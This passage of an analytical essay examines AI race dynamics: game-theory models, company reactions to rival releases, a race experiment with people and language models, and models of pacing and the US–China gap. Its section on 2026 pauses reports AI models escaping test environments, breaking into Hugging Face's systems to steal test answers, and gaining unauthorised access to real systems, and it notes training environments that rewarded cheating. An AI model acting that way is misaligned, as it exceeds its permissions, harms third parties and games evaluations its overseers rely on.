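Development costs the firms nothing in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, so a follower never has a financial reason to drop out. In older models of patent races, where firms compete to be the first to make an invention, research is expensive, and a firm that has fallen far behind may decide that its small chance of winning isn't worth the cost.

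Suppose the prize is worth $1 billion and staying in the race costs $150 million. A follower with a 10% chance of winning expects $100 million and should give up. If a breakthrough raises its chance to 40%, it expects $400 million and should continue. The leader could take its time while the follower was out of the race, but now it has a competitor. The breakthrough could therefore affect the leader much more than the narrower gap alone would.

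The gaps in late 2026 seem too small to discourage followers. Moonshot is about three months behind the leader and Amazon about six, and both are still releasing models. Followers can save money by learning from the leader's published methods or by distilling its models. Governments and large companies may also fund a follower that has little chance of making a profit. Start-ups that would have to build a leading model from scratch are more likely to be discouraged.

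A follower that is fairly close behind may gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Riskier versions are more capable, so they offer a better chance of winning. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so catching up raises the shared risk. But if the countries are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, it takes the risk because it has little chance of winning any other way. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk.

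Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot produce this result because its runner-up threatens to gamble but never does. A gap-closing release that brings a desperate follower level with the leader could make the follower safer and the leader less safe. The total effect depends on which of them was more likely to cause a disaster.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar split in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two countries each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything), and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the countries are nearly level, both race unless they consider a catastrophe extremely bad. When the gap is wider, the leader may pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower races in the hope of overtaking it. If both believe losing control would be bad enough, both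 pause.

So a wide gap can keep the leader careful without making the world safe, since a reckless follower may still win. The 15% figure is a rough reading of expert surveys. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The finding about the gap doesn't depend on that campaign, but the campaign is relevant to the claim that countries may soon find a pause to be in their own interest.

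### More firms sharing the same resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, look at the number of competitors instead of the distance between them. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe if it does. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of the pool into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' formula, this model includes both earlier-arrival harm and racing harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper that builds on these models, estimates the size of each part of the pressure to race.

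This result matters for the argument, made in defence of Claude 3, that equal competitors divide investment and so slow the frontier. Suppose that a single firm with 100 units of resources would put 40 into speed and 60 into safety. If two firms have 50 units each and both put 30 into speed, total spending on speed rises to 60, even though the industry has no more money. The winning firm has spent only 20 on its own safety instead of 60. These numbers are invented, but the changes go in the same direction as in the model. In that case, splitting the leader's money would not slow the frontier, and each developer would have less to spend on safety.

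The comparison with a gap-closing release isn't exact, because a follower that improves its model was usually competing already, so the number of firms stays the same. The result applies best when a release turns a company that nobody took seriously into a contender, or when open weights let new developers start close to the frontier. The pool of resources also isn't fixed in practice, as the fundraising after Claude 3 suggests.

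In the model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of competitors. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, more resources can make development safer when there are few competitors, because firms can then spend more on both safety and speed. In that case, a follower that catches up by buying more chips could make AGI arrive sooner but also less likely to cause a catastrophe.

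In a large enough market, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda reasons that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could help explain why some companies ask for regulation while continuing to compete. It also means a developer's decision to race is poor evidence that it considers the risk small.

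By the same reasoning, a leader could respond to a closer rival by committing to spend more on safety and move more slowly. Its rivals would then have less reason to rush and would slow down too, which may leave every firm better off. The commitment has to be one that rivals can see and believe, unlike the private assurance that Amodei reportedly gave in 2022.

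## How developers and test subjects react when rivals close in

Theory alone can't settle whether a close rival makes a developer less careful. The behavioral evidence consists of a few episodes in which one company's release visibly affected another, reports about safety testing, and an experiment in which volunteers played a simplified AI race. Companies rarely explain their schedules, so most of the episodes can be interpreted in more than one way.

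Three releases drew a well-documented reaction:

| Release | Kind | Who reacted | Release dates | Spending and staff | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | New product, mostly existing capability | Google | Earlier | More for AI products | Faster reviews, more tolerance of risk |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Gap-closing | OpenAI | Promise of earlier releases | No clear change | No public evidence of change |
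| Gemini 3, November 2025 | Frontier-pushing | OpenAI | Disputed | Shift from advertising to ChatGPT | No public evidence of change |

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI had no clear technical lead when it released ChatGPT. Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but let only a small number of people try it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) reports that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought the technology behind ChatGPT was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. The release therefore raised the public frontier only slightly, if at all. ChatGPT was new because it was free and anyone could use it, and Google feared for its $149 billion search business.

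Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the company planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023, according to a *New York Times* article that Khaleej Times republished. Google also gave a team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, Quartz reports. Google used a "Green Lane" process to push the staff who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them faster. Teams developing AI would conduct some reviews of their own work, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted.

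Before Google released its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, one employee who tested it called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its scuba-diving advice could kill someone, according to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Meta came under similar pressure. Its employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained that Meta's chatbot had been boring "because it was made safe".

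Google is the clearest case of a developer taking less care because of a rival, but people disagree about why it had held back before. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports two explanations from a federal antitrust trial. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that the company had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to release the technology because of factual errors and toxic output. The Justice Department argued that Google had delayed to protect its search monopoly. Each side had an interest in its own explanation, since Google wanted to look responsible and the government needed to show that Google had harmed consumers.

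If Raghavan was right, ChatGPT probably led Google to release a chatbot it still considered unready, because the testers' comments suggest that Google had not fixed the errors. If the Justice Department was right, the earlier delay had little to do with safety. A chatbot would have taken searches from Google's advertising business, and once ChatGPT threatened to take them anyway, waiting no longer protected that business. Either way, ChatGPT changed when Google released its chatbot. The faster reviews and higher tolerance for risk are harder to dismiss, because they changed the safety process itself.

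Still, Google's reviewers were mainly looking for bias, errors and other faults that could embarrass the company. A company that rushes those checks might be much more careful with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### OpenAI's forecasts and its reactions to rivals

OpenAI considered the effect on rivals before it released GPT-4, a clearly frontier-pushing model, in March 2023. In the GPT-4 system card, the company wrote that it worried about races that lower safety standards and speed up AI development. It had asked expert forecasters how the launch's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect that risk. They predicted that publicising the model more quietly than GPT-3 would reduce acceleration, and so would waiting another six months, which OpenAI did not do.

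The system card gives no figures for these forecasts, and nobody can check what a later launch would have done. But OpenAI also wrote that, judging from recent releases, keeping publicity quiet helps less when a new capability is easy for people to use. That fits Google's reaction to ChatGPT, which was more a response to the product's popularity than to any advance in the underlying model.

DeepSeek's R1 provoked the most direct public statement of racing by a leader. A week after its release, Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later. But it had planned since December to release o3-mini around the end of January, so R1 can't have moved the date by much. R1 may have had more effect on the terms of the release, since Altman announced after R1 appeared that free ChatGPT users would get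 o3-mini too.

Gemini 3 put Google ahead of OpenAI on many public benchmarks. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" of his own in a memo. OpenAI paused its advertising plans and moved resources to improving ChatGPT, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in The Keyword's *OpenAI pauses plans to bring ads to ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the company had been working on the model for many months and that the code red did not determine its release date.

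The known setbacks from this code red were to advertising and other products. A company trying to catch up can take staff and chips from many kinds of work, not only safety. So evidence that a developer hurried does not by itself show that it became less careful.

### Shorter tests and weaker promises

Reports of shorter safety testing are more direct evidence of how careful developers are, but they describe a trend, not a reaction to any one release. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet its May launch date. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that testers who used to get months with a new OpenAI model now got days, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

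Both accounts could be true. A week of automated tests may find more than a month of manual ones, and a model that differs little from its predecessor needs fewer new tests. But automated tests mostly check for problems someone has already thought of. A shorter schedule is a bigger problem for testers who need time to discover how a new model can fail.

Companies have also changed their written policies with rivals in mind. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its risk thresholds. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

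Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Semafor reports that one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy makes much the same argument against pausing alone as the company's June statement.

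This is strong evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason. Even so, a company may want to drop an expensive promise whatever its rivals do, and citing them sounds more respectable than citing the cost. Anthropic's argument also doesn't depend on the size of the gap, since it would apply to a leader a year ahead as long as less careful developers were following.

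### Why OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026

The leading developers were close together in the summer of 2026, yet two of them slowed some of their work. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

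OpenAI then stopped reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI also delayed the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, after early tests suggested the model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Part of the slowdown continued after training resumed, because OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the model activity it covers.

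Anthropic described a similar pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It then stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. (An environment is a set of tasks, with rewards, in which a model learns by trial and error.) Most of this training had resumed by the end of August.

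Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that neither company stopped development altogether. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on its products. But the pauses still count against the simplest version of the racing argument, that a developer with a close rival can't risk slowing down at all. The pauses could have at least three causes.

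The incidents best explain the timing and content of the pauses. Both companies stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong, or closely related ones, and used the time to improve how they isolated their test environments and monitored their models. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). But in its own account, the company names the incident and Astra's test results as the two developments that made the work urgent. OpenAI's written commitment, in its framework, to pause if a model reached the Critical level probably mattered too. Anthropic, however, paused even though it had dropped its own promise six months earlier.

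Regulation may have made OpenAI more willing to wait, because a company loses less by delaying a model voluntarily if it expects officials to hold it up anyway. In the preceding two months, US export controls had led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay Astra. But the government's restrictions applied to access to finished models, so they explain a delayed release better than a pause in training.

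Rivalry can also push companies towards caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic, both reportedly preparing to go public, were competing to look more attentive to safety. That competition may explain why Anthropic published its account 13 days after OpenAI's. It explains the pause itself less well, because the pause had lasted several weeks by then and so had probably begun before OpenAI announced its own.

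An earlier slowdown at Anthropic helps separate these causes, because it came before the summer's incidents and government restrictions. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

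Anthropic had just introduced Claude Mythos Preview, so the freeze is consistent with the idea that a developer in the lead is freer to take more care. Anthropic instead says the reason was that Mythos was a tempting target for attackers and that its own faults were piling up. Competition may have caused the faults by encouraging Anthropic to produce environments too quickly, but the company doesn't say so.

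In all these cases, carelessness had begun to hurt the developer. A model that cheats in training is a worse product, and a model that breaks into another company's systems exposes its developer to lawsuits and new rules. The pauses therefore show that close rivals will slow down to fix problems that hurt them. They are much weaker evidence that rivals would slow down to address risks that would mainly harm other people.

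No one can tell whether the pauses would have been longer if one company had been far ahead. Many employees thought competition was holding them back. In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 of them wrote that every company and country faced "intense competitive pressure". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

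### People playing a race

An experiment avoids some of these problems because every player faces known rules. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people recruited online and asked each to act as a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

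The danger was a setback that wiped out all of a player's points. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer one, and its probability was

q = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Each player gains by being slightly less careful than the other, but both do badly if neither is careful. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If both players always choose Safe, they tie and each gets 9 + 50 = 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and has 110.4 points, with a 10% chance of losing them, for an average of 99.4. The other player gets 8.6. If both always choose Unsafe, they tie with 68 points each, but each has a 90% chance of losing them, for an average of only 6.8.

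The results did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe about equally often when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and it differed from the other two. The test statistics imply that this group chose Unsafe more often, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

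Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, using logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. The odds were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then do so about 65% of the time. Being a step further ahead had a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), which would lower the same person's rate from 50% to 43%.

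The evidence on position is fragile. The coefficient applies only when both players have just chosen Safe, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first move (−0.238, p = 0.113). If a player last chose Unsafe and the opponent chose Safe, the analysis adds 0.466 and the coefficient becomes 0.170, so being ahead goes with slightly more unsafe play. In the preregistered type of regression, both the opponent's move (p = 0.057) and position (p = 0.064) narrowly miss significance.

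The game's rules may also have created the effect of a player's position. Players who expected to lose had no setback to fear, so choosing Unsafe only earned them more points. But a real developer that is behind can still cause a disaster and suffer from it.

If the effect is real, a frontier-pushing release may make the follower more reckless. The same coefficient applies to both players with opposite signs, because one player's lead is the other's deficit. Suppose two players are level and each chooses Unsafe half the time. If one moves a step ahead, the leader's rate of choosing Unsafe falls to 43% and the follower's rises to 57%, so the average stays at 50%. A gap-closing release would shift recklessness back from the follower to the leader, as some of the race models suggest, without increasing the total.

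Players are more likely to choose Unsafe after an opponent does, so one Unsafe choice can lead to more. How a developer gets ahead could therefore matter more than how far ahead it gets. A leader that visibly skips tests may provoke its followers more than one that gains the same lead carefully. The researchers caution that the link between players' choices is an association, since each move depends on everything both players have done before.

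The company cases loosely fit this picture. Google after ChatGPT and OpenAI after Gemini 3 were reacting to a rival that had just publicly passed them. Both changed their plans more visibly than OpenAI did after R1, which only matched OpenAI's models on some tests. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Google also had a much larger business to lose.

Every participant in the experiment had exactly one rival and competed for the same prize, so none of the results show how much less often people would choose Unsafe without competition. The experiment also leaves out the main feature of catastrophic risk, harm to others, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

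### Language models playing the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the race with language models as players. They first reanalysed the human data and got almost the same coefficients, 0.606 and −0.295. This confirms the original calculation but doesn't test the finding on new data.

Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%. People chose it 56% of the time. Individual people varied widely, but most models kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

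The models also responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead and in 33% when it was last, which resembles the proposed human pattern. But when the prompt described the company's executive as highly willing to take risks, the order reversed, with 63% for leaders and 50% for players in last place. This may only be because players who often choose Unsafe tend to end up in front. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe at similar rates in both positions, 84% for leaders and 87% for players in last place.

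Some of these choices may reflect confusion about the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model that loses track of who is ahead can't respond sensibly to falling behind. The team did not run this test on the seven models it compared with people, so it is unclear how far those models had the same problem.

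The prompt often affected the models' choices more than the race did. Describing the executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human subjects' own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference. The models' choices are therefore poor evidence of how the people who run AI companies would react to a rival.

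## What happens to the gap when the leader speeds up or slows down

A rival's release can hurry a leading developer, as ChatGPT hurried Google. A leader's release can also speed up its followers, who learn from the better model and may soon release better models of their own. If one of those models then prompts the leader to release its next model sooner, a frontier-pushing release has led to a gap-closing one and then to another frontier-pushing one. When a leader slows down, its followers have less to learn from. The late-2026 dispute over pacing is mainly about how much they would slow.

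### How followers learn from a frontier release

A leader can help a follower just by showing that something can be done. A follower may have ten promising ideas and enough chips to test two of them at full scale. Once a leader shows that a certain kind of model works, the follower has a much better sense of which ideas to test, even without access to the model. For example, only selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, but a Chinese security analyst still saw it as a sign of how far behind China was. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, quotes the analyst as describing China as still sharpening swords while the other side had a Gatling gun.

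Published methods also save followers many experiments that they would struggle to afford. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Followers make up for some of this difference by using their chips more efficiently, which is how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. Even if a leader stops publishing, employees who change jobs still take methods with them.

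Distillation copies what a model can do without copying its weights. The follower sends a large number of questions to the stronger model, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This can take far fewer attempts than having the follower's model find good answers by trial and error. If the follower's model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one correct solution to learn from, while a stronger model that succeeds half the time needs about two.

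Anthropic says that Chinese developers use false accounts to get round its access controls. In February 2026 it reported more than 16 million exchanges through 24,000 such accounts, according to SolaScript's *2028* (2026), a blog post about the policy paper. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, that would be 16 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in pre-training but a large number of worked examples for post-training. A follower that relies on distillation still has to wait for access to the stronger model and needs a lot of computing power, and a model trained only to imitate another will rarely surpass it.

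Followers can also use the leader's model in their own research, for example to write training code or find faults in experiments. This may become more important than distillation as models improve, since it could give followers some of the speed-up that METR measured inside Anthropic. Investment probably takes longest to narrow the gap. A striking release convinces investors that the market is large, and some back the leader's competitors, who must then buy chips and train models on them.

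A company that keeps a model internal can still give followers some of this help. If it announces what the model can do, followers learn that those capabilities are possible, and investors take notice.

### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of the gap in 2026 range from under two months to about seven, mostly because they measure different things. Raschka counts the days since a public closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the lag over several months, using Epoch AI's capability index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index for cybersecurity. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones.

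| Followers | Index | Date or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Ergo, the best American open-weight model | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Best open-weight models | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when measured | Epoch's cybersecurity index | 2026 | 6–7 months |
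| Chinese models | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |

Some of the differences come from the dates used to measure the lag. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though its score had not changed. The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 on 16 July but posted its weights eleven days later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Raschka uses the date the weights were posted and gets a lag of 95 days at release, while using 16 July would give 84.

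The estimates also cover different developers and years. Epoch AI's seven-month average for China includes gaps of up to 14 months, while the four-month average covers only part of 2026. Open-weight models are a poor stand-in for Chinese ones, because Ergo is American and some Chinese developers now keep their best models closed. The lags at release that Raschka lists show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. Edwards and Emberson found that the average gap widened slightly, from three months in an October 2025 analysis to four in May 2026.

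The choice of tests can hide a gap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging models from every year on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. When the leader and the follower both get nearly everything right on an old test, their scores barely differ even if one is much more capable. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart in performance. That difference could mean a lag of a few weeks or half a year, depending on how fast scores are rising.

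Even on one index, the same gap can look different in points than in months. Open-weight models' four-month lag corresponded to an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI measured from September 2024, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The two figures are consistent if the frontier had recently risen faster than that, or in large jumps. A follower still improving at the older pace would then need more than four months to reach the leaders' present level.

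Counting unreleased models changes the estimated gap even more. In the forum exchange *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the gap at under two months because Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Another replied that Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. On that reasoning, the true gap was about six months.

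A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. scaling01 writes that the length of the software tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. On that trend, a follower four months behind can do tasks half as long as the leader's, and a follower seven months behind can do tasks about 30% as long.

### A simple model of the gap

A gap can stay the same size for years while both sides advance, if the follower learns more from the leader when it is further behind. An invented example shows how. Let one unit be the progress the leader makes in a month at its usual pace. The follower makes 0.4 units of progress a month by its own efforts, plus a tenth of the gap through what it learns from the leader. If the gap is g units, its change per month is

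1 − (0.4 + 0.1g) = 0.6 − 0.1g.

The leader advances 1 unit a month. At a gap of 2 units, the follower advances 0.6 units a month and falls further behind. At a gap of 10, it advances 1.4 and narrows the gap. The gap settles at 6, where both advance at the same speed. A gap of 6 is near Epoch AI's average for Chinese models, but the other numbers are arbitrary.

Suppose the leader finds a new method that immediately takes it 3 units further. The gap jumps to 9 units, so the follower has more to learn and speeds up. After t months, the leader's extra lead is 3e^(−0.1t), or 0.9 units after a year. The leader is still 3 units further on than it would have been without the method, so the follower is 2.1 units further on than it would have been.

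After a frontier push, the frontier stays 3 units higher, so dangerous capabilities arrive correspondingly earlier unless later progress slows. The leader's wider lead, however, mostly disappears within a year. A developer that pushes the frontier hoping to gain time for safety work would have to use that time quickly.

The effect of a follower's leap on the gap also fades. If the follower jumps 2 units, the gap falls from 6 to 4 but returns to 5.4 after a year, because the follower has less left to learn. The leader may respond to the closer rival by raising its pace to 1.1 units a month. The gap would then grow towards 7, and the follower's pace would also rise towards 1.1. The gap-closing release would have sped up both developers and eventually left the follower further behind than before.

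If the leader slows to 0.7 units a month, the follower at first continues at 1 unit a month because the gap is still 6. As the gap narrows, the follower learns less from the leader, until the gap settles at 3, half its original size, and the follower also advances 0.7 units a month. After a year, the leader is 3.6 units short of where it would have been without the slowdown, and the follower is 1.5 units short of where it would have been.

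A chart of lags in months would understate that loss. The gap in capability halves to 3 units, but the leader now takes 4.3 months to cover 3 units at its slower pace, so the measured lag falls only from 6 months to 4.3.

### What today's lag cannot settle

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the important question for pacing is what the gap between the United States and China would look like if American companies slowed down. They divide China's AI capabilities into two parts. The home-grown part comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The American-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning researchers, and the use of American models in research.

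In the example, these parts correspond roughly to the 0.4 units and the tenth of the gap. The match isn't exact, because a developer may go on buying smuggled chips however small the gap is. But the division shows why today's lag is a poor guide. Imagine a more independent follower that advances 0.8 units a month by itself and learns only a thirtieth of the gap. It would also trail by 6 units when the leader advances 1 unit a month, so nobody could tell the two followers apart by measuring the present gap. They would respond very differently to a slowdown:

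| Leader's pace per month | Follower that depends on the leader (0.4 + g/10) | More independent follower (0.8 + g/30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gap stays at 6 | Gap stays at 6 |
| 0.7 | Gap settles at 3 | Follower catches up after 33 months |
| 0.5 | Gap settles at 1 | Follower catches up after 15 months |
| 0 | Follower catches up after 9 months | Follower catches up after 7 months |

If the leader stopped, either follower would soon catch up. At half speed, the leader could stay slightly ahead of the dependent follower for years, but it would lose its lead over the more independent one in just over a year.

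Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of China's progress would continue if American progress slowed. Anthropic's policy paper stresses distillation and access to American chips, which makes Chinese developers look dependent. Epoch AI's account of followers that get more out of fewer chips suggests more independence. tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation particular attention because it may contribute a lot and is one of the easier factors to address.

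### The argument over pacing

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier company would host embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that coordinated pacing could provide more time without giving up the American lead.

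The last two steps have different effects on the gap. A limit that binds only American companies is like the leader slowing to 0.7 while the follower can still catch up. If an agreement also held Chinese developers to 0.7, the gap would stay at 6 units.

A common limit therefore also protects whoever is ahead when it begins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a reason to have somebody other than the leading companies set the limit, not a reason to reject one.

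Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, proposing five principles for an American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves its successors, and pacing. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He responded to the worry that China would catch up by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also supports three bills in Congress, including the AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

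The simple model leaves out one of Amodei's reasons for staying in front, which is that safety practices can also spread from leader to follower. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but also works for others. Mowshowitz accepts that the effect is real and usually good, but he considers Anthropic's own standards far too low, so he thinks raising rivals to that level doesn't justify drawing them into a faster race.

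The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day in Lifland's post. It argued that the American lead over China is far shorter than the many years of slower progress it thinks necessary, so an international agreement is probably required. The group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

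This reply is strongest if Chinese developers are fairly independent. If the leader runs at half speed, the independent follower in the table catches up in 15 months. The leader makes about 8 months' worth of progress in that time, so the slowdown has delayed dangerous capabilities by less than 8 months. Against the dependent follower, the leader could run at half speed for four years, delaying the frontier by two years' worth of progress, and still be ahead. But its lead would then be only one unit, which leaves little room for a mistake or a theft.

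The measures Anthropic has adopted so far are much too small to use up the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but all are shorter than the three months by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the public frontier.

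### Spending compute instead of months

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that a lead of a few months is the wrong measure. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks only whether it would endanger national security. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart.

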